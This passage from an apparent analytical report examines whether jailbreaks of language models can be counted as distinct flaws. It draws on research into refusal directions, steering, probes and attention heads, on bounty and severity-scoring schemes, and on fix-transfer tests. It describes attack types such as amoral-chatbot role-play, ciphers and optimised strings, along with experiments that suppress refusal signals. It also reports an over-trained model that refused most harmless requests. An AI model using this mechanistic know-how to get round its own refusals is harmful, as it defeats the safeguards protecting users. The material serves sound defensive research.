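| Optimised nonsense | 0% | 0% | 0% | not tested |
| Role-play as an amoral chatbot | 4% | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Request hidden among harmless tasks | 2% | 14% | 0% | 2% |
| Request for an encyclopaedia article | 13% | 10% | 0% | 6% |
| Random vector of the same length | 66% | 57% | 61% | 71% |

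Almost any jailbreak vector stopped almost any type of jailbreak. Even the vector for optimised nonsense stopped every role-play attack in the sample on the three models where the researchers tested it. They conclude that the jailbreaks share a common component. In support of this, adding the vectors to plain harmful requests made Qwen give harmful answers to between 27% and 93% of them, while adding a random vector produced no harmful answers.

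Some results are harder to fit with a shared flaw. Translating the request into Italian was one of the weakest jailbreaks, working on Qwen for three of 352 requests (0.85%). Yet subtracting the Italian vector stopped about 96% of the successful jailbreaks of other types on that model. A vector from an attack that hardly ever works cannot contain much of what makes other attacks succeed.

A likely explanation is that subtracting any of these vectors pushes the activations back towards those of a plain harmful request, which the model refuses. The Italian vector worked less well on Vicuna 13B, where it left about 36% of jailbreaks working, compared with 0% to 13% for the vectors of effective jailbreak types. So the effective types probably have something more in common. But the steering test doesn't show how much of its result comes from what they share and how much from moving the activations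 back towards those of a plain harmful request.

The test's result can also depend on which jailbreak type the vector comes from. On Vicuna 13B, the vector for role-play as an amoral chatbot stopped all 20 encyclopaedia jailbreaks, but the encyclopaedia vector left seven of the 20 role-play jailbreaks working. A judge who used this test would therefore need another rule to decide whether those two types are duplicates.

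A cosine threshold for duplicates would be symmetric but, like a threshold for shared techniques, not transitive. For example, three vectors in a plane at angles of 0°, 50° and 100° have cosines of 0.64 between neighbours and −0.17 between the outer two, so a threshold of 0.5 would count each neighbouring pair as duplicates but not the outer pair.

The same activations can give very different counts. When Ball and colleagues plotted the activation differences, the jailbreaks formed clusters that mostly matched their types. They compared 13 effective types on Vicuna 13B, so counting clusters might give as many as 13 flaws, or perhaps somewhat fewer because some related types lay close together. The count would be close to one under the steering test.

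### More than one way to stop a refusal

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found several directions that control refusal, so there could be more than one internal signal for a jailbreak to suppress. They used a program to search for these directions instead of subtracting averages. The program looked for two properties: adding the direction makes the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones with little change to its other behaviour.

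They first looked for whole regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone consists of every combination

λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ

where the b's are directions at right angles to one another and the λ's are zero or positive, but not all zero. A three-dimensional cone is like the corner of a room: its three edges are the b's, and every arrow from the corner into the room belongs to it. The researchers found cones with up to five dimensions in all the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models they tested, though larger cones contained more directions that worked poorly.

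A cone contains infinitely many directions, so we can't count flaws by counting directions. Counting the cone's edges doesn't work either, because directions at right angles can still affect each other. Wollschläger and colleagues found a refusal direction at right angles to the ordinary one. Removing either direction in the early layers weakened the other in later layers, because the layers in between had mixed them.

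They therefore proposed a stricter condition, representational independence. Let x be the activation at a given layer, and let x₋ᵤ be the activation at that layer if direction u has been removed throughout the model. Directions u and v are independent if, at every layer the researchers examine,

cos(x, v) = cos(x₋ᵤ, v) and cos(x, u) = cos(x₋ᵥ, u)

Under this condition, removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the other appears. The search found several directions that came close to meeting it and still controlled refusal, although each new one tended to be less effective than the last. On Gemma 2 2B, removing several together made the model answer harmful requests more often than removing one did. Removing four or more had a higher success rate than removing the ordinary refusal direction. If they had all been versions of the same mechanism, removing more of them should have added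 little.

A jailbreak writer can only change the prompt, not remove directions from the model. To test whether a prompt could suppress an independent direction, the researchers optimised nonsense strings to do it. The strings suppressed the direction and produced harmful answers 36% of the time. The optimisation also rewarded an agreeable opening, which may explain some of this success. More importantly, the researchers chose which direction to attack, so their experiment shows that two jailbreaks could exploit independent mechanisms, but not that any existing jailbreaks do.

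The number of independent mechanisms is also uncertain. The program learned every direction from the same example answers, which the researchers had produced using the ordinary refusal direction. They acknowledge that this may have prevented the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, calculated a separate direction for each of 11 reasons for refusing, including hate speech, help with crimes, requests that lack necessary information and tasks the model can't perform. Cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, the same range as for the jailbreak vectors, and some pairs were nearly at right angles. But when the researchers added the directions one at a time, nearly all made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. The main difference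 between the directions was in how the models worded their refusals.

Removing directions showed differences that adding them had not. Removing the safety direction sharply reduced refusals on safety grounds, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of requests in the categories unrelated to safety. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into smaller features and found that many categories shared a core set, while each also had features of its own.

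The refusal directions for an unanswerable question and a hate-speech request can replace each other, even though the model has different reasons to decline each. This weakens the case for using interchangeable jailbreak vectors as evidence that the jailbreaks are the same flaw.

### Harmfulness and refusal as separate signals

A model might answer a harmful request because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but still doesn't refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang et al., 2025) reports that these failures can look different inside the model. At the last token of the user's request, activations clustered by whether the prompt was harmful, while at the last token of the whole prompt, after the markers that end the user's turn, they clustered by whether the model would refuse.

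Steering along either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't show that the two directions represent different things. *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, the researchers' online summary, describes a test that could. They added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering a harmless request along the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while steering it along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No".

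One reader objected that "No" in this test is an answer, not a refusal, so the refusal direction might not cause real refusals. The researchers replied that the direction may act shallowly, by making the model produce words typical of refusing. The two directions are still separate even if the objection is right, but the name "refusal direction" may overstate the evidence.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks weaken the refusal signal while the model still represents the request as harmful. Jailbreaks might therefore be grouped by how they affect the refusal and harmfulness signals. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured both signals for three attacks on Llama 3.1 8B and found a different pattern for each. The table gives the results at layer 27, measured before the model writes anything.

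| Prompt | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | strong | strong |
| Persona the model must adopt | strong | suppressed |
| Request reworded by another model | suppressed | active |
| Request disguised as computer code | suppressed | suppressed |
| Harmless request | weak | weak |

By this measure the three attacks exploit three flaws, or two if the attack disguised as code combines the other two. The reworded request is the most surprising because it succeeded even though the refusal direction was active. Perhaps the direction loses its effect later in the model, or at that layer it measures something other than a decision to refuse. Either way, a weak refusal signal at one layer isn't a reliable sign of a successful jailbreak.

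The grouping also depends on when researchers measure the activations. Chua and colleagues repeated their analysis on the first 32 tokens of the answers, using directions calculated from answers. Both signals were now strong for the persona and the reworded request, which clustered with other harmful answers. The attack disguised as code stayed separate, with weaker signals. The attacks therefore formed three groups while the model was reading the prompt and two while it was writing the answer. The study tested only one method of each type, so it is unclear whether, for example, every persona attack leaves the same pattern.

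Ball and colleagues had earlier found that most effective jailbreaks weakened what they called the harmfulness direction, though the amount of weakening didn't track success. On Qwen, for example, a role-play jailbreak that worked 97% of the time weakened it relatively little. But their harmfulness direction may partly have measured refusal, because they measured it at the end-of-request marker, close to where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal. When Ball and colleagues averaged over all the tokens of the request instead, the weakening was less pronounced on three of the four models.

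These findings suggest a new way to sort the four reports. R1 and R2 might suppress refusal and leave the harmfulness signal intact, as the persona attack did. R4 might also suppress refusal, like the string that Arditi and colleagues examined. R3 might suppress both refusal and the harmfulness signal if its cipher works like the code disguise. The reports would then form two groups, {R1, R2, R4} and {R3}. A judge who filed R3 under role-play would also count two groups, but they would be {R1, R2, R3} and {R4}.

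### Probes that fail on unfamiliar attacks

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. If all jailbreaks changed the same internal features, a probe trained to detect successful jailbreaks of some types should also detect successful jailbreaks of other types. Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, tested this on five open models, using 10,800 jailbreak attempts made from 35 attack methods and 300 harmful requests.

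The probes read the activations at the last token of the prompt and predicted whether the attempt would succeed. Half of the training and test examples were successes, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the test data contained the same methods as the training data, the probes were right over 80% of the time on three models and at least 70% on the other two.

The researchers then trained new probes on the ten most successful methods, leaving out one method each time. The probes were often less accurate than guessing when tested on the left-out method, and their average accuracy was typically below 70%. The probes for Ministral 8B, which the researchers say had no safety fine-tuning, were the exception and did consistently better on left-out methods.

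Kirch and colleagues read this as evidence that different methods exploit different features of the prompt. But success rates varied greatly between methods, so a probe could have done well on familiar methods by identifying which one was used and predicting from its success rate. Such a probe would be useless on a new method, even one that exploited the same flaw as the familiar ones.

Kirch and colleagues also used the probes to decide how to alter the models' activations, and the alterations made the models more or less likely to comply with plain harmful requests. The most effective probes were non-linear, meaning they could learn patterns more complicated than a single direction. The probes had evidently learned something that influences compliance, and not just labels for attack methods. But the experiment doesn't show that the features differ between methods, and the researchers accept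 that universal features might exist that their probes couldn't detect.

In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, Kadali and Papalexakis (2026) found activation patterns that separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts in several open models. They warn that a layer where the two are easy to separate need not be the layer that causes the jailbreak. For instance, a probe might detect that a prompt is long and full of rules, which is true of many jailbreaks that exploit different flaws and of many that fail.

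The probe and steering results don't directly contradict each other. To stop a jailbreak, steering only has to restore some signal that leads to refusal. A probe can predict success on a new method only if the same feature separates successes from failures there too. If two jailbreaks disable different parts of the same refusal mechanism, the same steering could stop both, even though a probe trained on one fails to predict when the other succeeds.

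### Why a shared final effect does not prove a shared flaw

In every successful jailbreak, however the prompt works, the process that would have produced a refusal has failed by the time the model gives a harmful answer. Activations shortly before the answer are therefore likely to have something in common across all successful jailbreaks, so finding a shared feature there is weak evidence that the jailbreaks exploit the same flaw.

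As a simplified example, suppose the refusal signal is the sum of two components, one that reacts to dangerous words and one that reacts to the user's apparent purpose. The model refuses if the total is above 5. A plain harmful request gets 4 from each component, for a total of 8. A cipher that hides the words cuts the first component to zero, and a respectable cover story cuts the second to zero. Either attack alone lowers the total to 4, so both succeed.

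The two attacks would look identical to someone who measured only the total. Steering would seem to confirm that they are the same, since adding 4 to the total would stop both. But repairing the component that reacts to words would stop only the cipher, so a CVE analyst would count two flaws. In fuzzing, stack hashes sometimes grouped separate bugs together for a similar reason.

Still, if a model's safety depends on one signal that many kinds of prompt can suppress, that dependence is itself a weakness, and a developer may be able to fix it. Chua and colleagues, for example, trained models to link the harmfulness and refusal signals, which made several attacks less effective. Grouping the attacks together makes sense for planning such a fix, but the group is too broad for paying bounties, as were the groups based on the most general causes.

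The refusal direction can still be useful as evidence that two jailbreaks are different. If one jailbreak suppresses refusal and leaves the harmfulness signal strong, while another does the reverse on the same model, they probably differ in some way that matters for repair. But differences between activations can also be trivial. The Italian translations changed the activations a great deal with very little effect on the model's behaviour.

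### Tracing attacks to earlier components

Better evidence of a shared flaw would come from the components that feed the refusal signal. If two jailbreaks disturb the same few components, and both would fail if those components worked normally, they have more in common than their outcome.

Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, looked for such components in Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B. They identified the attention heads that contribute to the refusal direction, then compared the heads' activity on plain harmful requests and on successful jailbreaks of the same requests. Some heads in the early layers were active on the plain requests but much less active on the jailbreaks, because the text of the jailbreak template suppressed them. Other heads in the middle layers stayed active on both. This fits the finding that a model can represent a request as harmful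 without refusing it.

To test whether the early heads matter, Yin and colleagues suppressed eight of them while the model processed plain requests that it normally refused. The rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to over 95%. Suppressing these heads is therefore enough to cause a jailbreak, but the researchers say there may be other routes, so real jailbreaks don't necessarily suppress them.

They also pooled all types of attack, including optimised strings and requests reworded by another model, so their results can't show whether each type suppresses the same heads or whether the average combines several patterns. Even the pooled samples were small, because only 378 of roughly 10,000 attempts on Llama-2 and 176 on Llama-3 met their conditions.

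In *ASGuard*, Park, Park and Kang (2025) studied one type of jailbreak, in which the attacker rewrites a request in the past tense. They compared the components involved in successful and failed attempts, and in each of four open models they found a small set of attention heads involved only in the successes. They then switched those heads off.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after |
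|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42% | 29% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51% | 41% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 38% | 34% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 28% | 22% |

Switching off random heads lowered the attacks' success rate by only one or two percentage points, so the chosen heads do play a part. But they were not necessary for most of the successes, because most of the attacks still worked without them. Park and colleagues think switching heads off is too blunt, and they went on to train the model to rely less on the chosen heads.

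Neither experiment compares two types of jailbreak at the level of individual components. To do so, a tester could run a plain request that the model refuses and save the output of each early component. The tester would then run jailbreak A on the same request and put the saved outputs back, a few components at a time, to find the smallest set that restores the refusal. Restoring the same set during jailbreak B would show whether B depends on it too. The tester would then repeat the procedure starting with B.

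If each set stops both jailbreaks, that is good evidence of a shared weakness. If each stops only the jailbreak it came from, they probably exploit different weaknesses. If A's set stops both but B's stops only B, the jailbreaks may overlap, as R1 and R3 would if R3 needed both a role-play weakness and a cipher weakness. The tester would have to repeat these tests on many requests and compare the results with those from random sets of the same size.

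The choice of components still matters. Restoring the model's entire state at one layer, at every token the later layers read, would stop any jailbreak, because the later layers would then have only the plain request to work on. Every jailbreak would therefore seem to share a flaw. If the components were single attention heads, two jailbreaks that suppress neighbouring heads with the same function would look unrelated. Park and colleagues ran into a version of this problem. The other main type of component, the blocks that process each token separately, appeared in both the successful and the failed attacks, and only the attention heads distinguished them.

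Backup components can also mislead the tester. If either of two heads can trigger a refusal alone, a jailbreak has to suppress both, but restoring either one will stop it. The tester might find one head for jailbreak A and the other for jailbreak B, and wrongly conclude that the jailbreaks exploit different weaknesses. Trying several alternative sets of components for each jailbreak would reduce this risk but take longer.

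### Access to the weights and separate classifiers

All these methods require the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it processes text. Anthropic or OpenAI could use these methods on their own models, but outside researchers couldn't check the results. 0DIN could use them on other companies' models only if the weights were public or the developers cooperated. Anyone who ran the attacks on a similar open model instead would have to assume that both models represent refusal in similar ways.

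A judge also needs more than the submitted prompt to calculate a jailbreak's vector. One prompt gives one activation difference, which mixes the effect of the jailbreak with that of the particular request. The judge would have to apply the jailbreak to dozens of requests, which is easy for a universal jailbreak with a fixed template but hard for one tailored to a single question.

It is uncertain how well the findings apply to the best current models. Most of the studies used open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and many of those models are several years old. Arditi and colleagues tested models with up to 72 billion parameters but warned that their results might not hold for proprietary or later models.

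The main model's refusal direction doesn't explain why a separate safety classifier missed an attack. Suppose two jailbreaks suppress the refusal direction in the same way, but one disguises the request so that an input classifier misses it, and the other makes the model write its answer in a form that an output classifier doesn't recognise. Based on the main model's activations, they would count as one flaw, although the developer has two classifiers to repair. If the classifiers are neural networks, the developer could compare the attacks using their activations too, but would then need a rule for jailbreaks that match in one system and differ in the other.

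## The view that jailbreaks are not separate flaws

Every way of grouping jailbreaks by fix, technique, cause or internal features assumes that a model has a definite number of flaws. The opposing view is that a jailbreak is just an error that a statistical system makes near the edge of what it has learned. The number of flaws would then depend on where one draws the lines between them, like the number of hills in rolling country. Google has come close to this view. It keeps jailbreaks out of its bounty programme, partly because its staff found them hard to tell apart.

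### A boundary with no faulty line

A programmer can repair a buffer overflow by adding the missing length check, but a trained safeguard has no missing line of code to add. A safety classifier, for example, scores how dangerous each request looks and blocks those above a threshold. It misses dangerous requests that it scores too low, and scores can change gradually as the wording changes.

Making a safeguard stricter can increase the number of flaws it appears to have. In a hypothetical series of seven prompts that ask for the same forbidden help, the first is pure role-play, the last is pure cipher, and each prompt in between has a little less role-play and a few more enciphered words than the one before. A classifier scores them 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If it blocks scores above 0.7, all seven get through in an unbroken series, which looks like one flaw. If the developer lowers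 the threshold to 0.4, the classifier blocks the middle three and leaves a gap between the two ends, which looks like two flaws.

Developers move such thresholds, as Anthropic did when it widened the safety margin for Fable 5, so a number that changes with the threshold is hardly a count of defects in the model.

Success is also a matter of degree. Brown and Jaycox (2024), two Google employees, describe trying to reproduce reports about AI products in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*. When an attempt fails, staff can't tell whether they made a mistake, the report is wrong, or the problem occurs only about once in a hundred tries. At that rate, they would need about 300 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A problem can also disappear and reappear as the model's training changes. Which prompts count as jailbreaks therefore depends on how often they have to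 work, and lowering the required success rate might join groups of jailbreaks that were separate.

The seven prompts are invented, however, and real jailbreaks may not be linked in this way. To check, a tester could take two known jailbreaks, write a series of prompts between them and see whether all of them work. Text changes by whole words, so the result would depend on how large a change the tester allowed at each step. The same jailbreaks might form thousands of isolated groups if each step could change only one word, but a single group if a step could add a whole new sentence.

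### Errors that follow from what a model learns

Some theoretical support for this view comes from older research on adversarial examples. These are typically images altered too slightly for a person to notice, but enough to make an image classifier name the wrong object. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas and colleagues argued that such errors follow from real patterns in the training data. These patterns help a classifier predict the right answer, but people don't notice them and small changes can reverse them.

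In one experiment, researchers altered pictures so that a classifier would mistake a dog for a cat, for example, and then labelled the altered dog "cat". To a person, the pictures looked like mislabelled photographs. The researchers trained a new classifier on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It did far better than guessing, so the invisible alterations must have carried real information about what cats look like. The first classifier had made its mistakes by relying on patterns that usually give the right answer.

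A safety classifier might similarly learn that certain vocabulary predicts dangerous requests. The pattern holds for most requests, but a dangerous request that avoids the vocabulary gets through. The developer can't simply delete the pattern, because the classifier uses it to catch the other dangerous requests.

The analogy is loose, since jailbreak writers usually change the whole prompt, not just a few invisible details. The argument also explains why errors occur better than it shows that nobody can count them. If a classifier relies on one pattern in vocabulary and another in tone, an attacker might exploit either, and the developer could list them as two weaknesses.

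### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

Google began paying for reports of bugs in its generative AI products in October 2023. After a year it had received over 140 reports, and about one in six had led a product team to make a change. Brown and Jaycox gave these reasons for leaving jailbreaks out:

- A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact on users hard to assess.
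- It is hard to write rules on duplicates that fit Google's principle of "first reporter wins".
- A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, and it may be infeasible to stop them all.

The difficulty of assessing impact has nothing to do with how to count flaws. The possibility of infinitely many jailbreaks doesn't determine whether they are separate flaws either, because infinitely many inputs can trigger a single software bug. In the fuzzing experiment by Klees and colleagues, over 57,000 crashing inputs triggered nine bugs.

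According to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Apostol Vassilev of the US standards agency NIST reached a similar conclusion mathematically in June 2026, by proving that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof extends Gödel's incompleteness theorems, which show that certain formal systems of mathematics must leave some true statements unproved. It implies that some gap will always remain, but the gaps could be entirely separate from one another, as the bugs in a large program usually are.

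The problem with duplicates is the most relevant of Google's reasons. If only the first reporter is rewarded, Google has to be able to tell whether a later report is a duplicate. Brown and Jaycox called this hard, but not impossible. Google planned to give researchers grants to study jailbreaks, partly to develop objective ways of identifying duplicates.

Google kept the exclusion when it launched a separate AI bounty programme in October 2025, but put more emphasis on how it repairs models. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* quotes the company as saying that a reward programme isn't "the right format for addressing content-related issues", which include jailbreaks. In *How we're securing the AI frontier*, Google executives Kotsovinos and Flynn (2025) ask people to report such issues through the feedback tools in Google's products. These tools record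 details such as the model version, which Google's safety teams need for "long-term, model-wide safety training".

If Google repairs its models this way, a jailbreak report is one more example for the next round of training. No repair is specific to that report, so the one-fix rule cannot be applied. This is probably the best practical argument for not counting jailbreaks.

The feedback tools do suit this approach. Gleave and a co-author, Barton-Cooper, tried the tools and found that they could flag an individual answer but could not describe the method that produced it. They object that this makes the tools unsuitable for reporting a serious universal jailbreak. Google might collect many examples of bad answers without learning that one technique had produced most of them.

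### Rates in place of counts

Someone who thinks jailbreaks can't be counted can still measure how well a model resists them. Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. Gemini 4 Neon's rate for biological misuse was 6.2%, so an attacker would need about 16 attempts on average. Other measures of difficulty include the cost estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* and the hours Davies's team needs to jailbreak a model.

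A tester who measures a success rate still has to decide which attacks to test. Suppose role-play works 30% of the time on some model and ciphers work 5% of the time. A test set with 90 role-play prompts and 10 ciphers gives an overall rate of 27.5%, while an even split gives 17.5%. Even without counting flaws, the tester has to decide how much weight each kind of attack deserves, which raises many of the same questions about which attacks belong together.

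Developers can also report severity. Google excludes jailbreaks from its own bounty, but it is helping Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and others develop a scale for rating their severity. Anthropic hopes a shared scale will help developers triage new findings and describe risks consistently to governments.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework

Anthropic published an early draft of the scale, called Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS), at the start of July 2026. SecurityBrief UK covered it on July 3. The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

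- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, such as vulnerability scanners and other public models. The top score of 4 means that it produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if many of the outputs are wrong and only an expert could pick out the good ones.
- **Breadth** is the number of distinct targets, tasks or types of attack on which the same technique works. A technique that works on only one software vulnerability scores 0.
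- **Ease of weaponisation** is how little effort and skill with language models an attacker needs to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, scores 0.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessment stops at CJS-0. Otherwise, the assessors add the four scores and convert the total to a level, which they may raise but can't lower.

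Anthropic gives examples of reasons to raise the level. A single output, such as a critical and hard-to-find vulnerability in widely used software, may be serious enough by itself, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The jailbreak may exploit a fundamental capability of the model that will take a long time to patch. It may also combine with other open findings to create a materially greater risk.

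Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical vulnerability disclosed in December 2021 in a widely used Java logging library. In the example, someone jailbreaks a model to find this vulnerability. Two versions are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool could have found it, so the jailbreak is relatively severe. Another version is set today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0.

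The model does the same thing each time, but the tools available to the attacker have changed. The scope rules from Google (2023) contained a simpler version of this idea, excluding harmful uses of an AI product that were already possible with other tools.

An assessor can judge capability gain from the outputs alone, but must decide whether two jailbreaks are the same to judge breadth and discoverability. Suppose the role-play report R1 is already public and a researcher confidentially submits R2, which has a new character and new wording. R2 gets the full score for discoverability if it is the same technique as R1, but might score 0 if it is a different one. The draft has no rule for telling techniques apart.

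Treating related jailbreaks as separate techniques can therefore lower their scores on both axes. The floor doesn't prevent this, because an assessor has to decide what the technique is before calculating the floor. A company that pays bounties saves money by merging reports, but it can make its published severity levels look better by splitting them. Gleave and Barton-Cooper argue that developers already have an incentive to understate severity, since a serious jailbreak damages their reputation.

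### 0DIN's score has the same gap

0DIN's scoring formula, which it calls the *Jailbreak Evaluation Framework (JEF)*, rates jailbreak "tactics". It measures rather different things from Anthropic's scale:

| Factor | Cyber Jailbreak Severity | Jailbreak Evaluation Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Gain over existing tools | Yes | No |
| Range of tasks or subjects | Yes | Yes |
| Number of vendors and models affected | No | Yes |
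| Quality of the answers | As part of capability gain | Yes |
| Effort needed to use it | Yes | No |
| Whether it is already public | Yes | No |
| Rule for telling techniques apart | None | None |

In 0DIN's worked example, a tactic affects three of five vendors and seven of ten models, works on two of three subjects, and produces answers with an average quality of 80%. The vendors and models contribute 2.55 points, the subjects 2, and answer quality 2.4, for a total of 6.95 out of 10.

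Now suppose the researcher had to reword the prompt for each vendor, and the three versions work on three, two and two models. If the judge considers them separate tactics, and they do equally well on subjects and quality, they score 5.35, 5.2 and 5.2, even though only the judge's grouping of the attacks has changed.

### Criticism of the severity framework

Resilient Cyber, a security newsletter, calls Anthropic's axes a solid foundation but objects that they leave out where people use the model. The same technique is much more dangerous on an AI agent that can change a company's live systems than on a customer service chatbot. Users of the scale could adjust for this themselves, but most organisations never did so with CVSS, the severity score for software vulnerabilities on which Anthropic modelled its scale.

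The newsletter also warns against using a severity score alone to decide what to fix first. CVSS base scores don't reflect whether attackers are exploiting a vulnerability or can reach it. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has stopped basing federal repair deadlines on them and adopted a decision procedure that accounts for such facts.

Another objection is that the companies writing the scale are grading their own models. The newsletter Resilient Cyber would prefer an independent body to run it, and warns that otherwise each laboratory and regulator may invent its own. It favours the AI Vulnerability Scoring System, a project of the security organisation OWASP, although the newsletter's author is a founding member of that project. Gleave and Barton-Cooper support Anthropic's initiative but want a standard that no single vendor controls, and recommend letting an independent expert hear appeals.

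According to Ferreira, the rating the Frontier Model Forum proposed in November covers capability gains, scope and ease of deployment. A common industry rating could make incompatible scales less likely. It would only partly answer the objection about self-grading, because the Forum's members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

### Why people still need units

Google avoids having to identify duplicate reports by not paying for jailbreaks, but others still have to. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose an independent clearinghouse that would credit finders and publish how often researchers jailbreak each model and how long repairs take. To produce these figures, its staff would have to decide when two reports describe the same problem.

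Google may face a similar task as a member of the Frontier Model Forum. In March 2025 the Forum's members agreed to share information about "vulnerabilities, weaknesses, and exploitable flaws", among other things, and the Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists jailbreaks as an example. A member that receives a warning from another has to work out whether it already knows about the problem.

A company could in principle pay for reports without counting separate flaws or deciding which reports are duplicates, by paying for each according to how much it improves the safeguards. Suppose retraining on either report A or report B alone would lower the attack success rate by 10 percentage points, and retraining on both would lower it by 12. If A arrives first, its finder earns 10 points' worth of reward and B's finder earns 2. Averaging over both possible orders gives each finder 6, a division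 that economists call the Shapley value.

But the company would have to estimate the effect of many combinations of reports, and twenty reports can be combined in over a million ways. The payments would also depend on which attacks the company used to measure success. A researcher could hardly predict or check their payment.

The argument from model-wide retraining is weaker if developers can make narrower repairs. Gleave and Barton-Cooper dispute Google's claim that fixes need long-term effort, because some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Anthropic's repair after the Fable 5 suspension also targeted one reported technique. If repairs regularly stop one recognisable group of attacks and leave others working, a developer can count those groups. A sceptic could reply that the developer created the group by choosing which examples to train on, but that is less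 convincing if the repair also stops attacks that look quite unlike the examples.

Blurred edges don't make a category useless either. Hills merge into one another, but map-makers still count them by requiring each summit to rise a minimum height above the ground connecting it to a higher one. A judge could similarly count the dips in the classifier's score across the series of seven prompts. There are two, one at each end, whether the threshold is 0.7 or 0.4. A real classifier's score probably has many shallow dips, so the judge would need to choose a minimum depth. That choice would be partly arbitrary, but the company could publish it in advance, and it would rarely affect whether the deepest dips are counted.

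## Does a fix for one jailbreak stop another?

If two jailbreaks count as the same vulnerability when one fix stops both, a developer can test a pair by building a fix from one and trying it on the other. In published experiments, a fix usually stops other versions of the same attack. Against unfamiliar attacks, some fixes stop as few as 10% of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, and others stop over 90%. Much of this difference seems to come from the kind of fix.

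### The fix-transfer table

Suppose a developer builds a separate fix from each of several attacks, using no examples of the others. Testing every fix against every attack gives a table with one row per fix and one column per attack. The entry in row i and column j is

F(i,j) = (former successes of attack j that the fix built from attack i stops) / (all former successes of attack j)

Here is such a table for the four reports, with invented numbers. R1 is the role-play, R2 the same role-play reworded, R3 the role-play in a cipher and R4 the string of optimised nonsense.

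| Fix built from | R1 | R2 | R3 | R4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| R2 | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.22 | 0.04 |
| R3 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.06 |
| R4 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The fixes for R1 and R2 each stop the other attack, so they describe one flaw. R4 is clearly separate. R3 is harder to place, because its fix stops most of R1 and R2 while their fixes let most of R3 through. There are three flaws if the developer requires an entry of at least 0.8 in both directions, and two if one direction is enough.

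The tester should try each fix on fresh prompts, because a classifier may have memorised its training examples. The diagonal entries, which show how well each fix stops the attack it was made for, also need to be high. If the fix for R4 stopped only half of R4's successes, its failure to stop R1 might just mean that it was a poor fix.

Chance can also inflate the entries. A prompt that works 70% of the time has a 30% chance of failing when rerun, even if it succeeded before and nothing has been fixed. The tester should therefore also rerun every attack on the unrepaired system for comparison.

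### Why the table needs a limit on false refusals

If a model refused every request, the whole table would be filled with ones, and all jailbreaks would count as a single flaw. *AttentionSwitch* (Obidov, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a case close to this in its comparison of defences on five open models. After further safety training on 60 harmful and 60 harmless examples, one model, OpenChat-3.5, refused 99.6% of harmful prompts of nine kinds, but the share of harmless requests it answered fell from 99.4% to 10.8%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 63.5% to 24.2%, about what guessing would give.

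The table is therefore meaningful only if every fix must keep false refusals below the same limit, such as 0.1% of a fixed set of harmless requests. A looser limit allows broader fixes, which make more attacks count as one flaw, so anyone who counts flaws under the one-fix rule should also report the limit.

The choice of harmless requests also matters. Obidov and colleagues tested their own defence on 500 ordinary requests and 250 that sound dangerous but are harmless in context. With the defence, Llama 3.1 8B answered 98.0% of the ordinary requests, down from 99.4%, but it refused 13.2% of the dangerous-sounding ones, up from 7.6%. A limit based only on ordinary requests would have missed most of the increase in refusals.

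Even a fix that stays below the limit may only have made the safeguard stricter in general. To check, a tester can make the old safeguard stricter until it refuses as many harmless requests as the repaired one, then run the attacks again. If the old safeguard now stops attack j as often as the repaired one does, a high F(i,j) is not evidence that i and j share a flaw.

### Four kinds of fix

Developers mostly choose among four kinds of fix, which tend to differ in breadth:

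| Kind of fix | What it acts on | Usual breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Text filter | Patterns of characters in the prompt | Copies and close rewordings |
| Retrained classifier | The prompt, the answer or both | Variants of known techniques, but often not unfamiliar ones |
| Further safety training | The model's own weights | Sometimes unrelated techniques, but sometimes harmless requests too |
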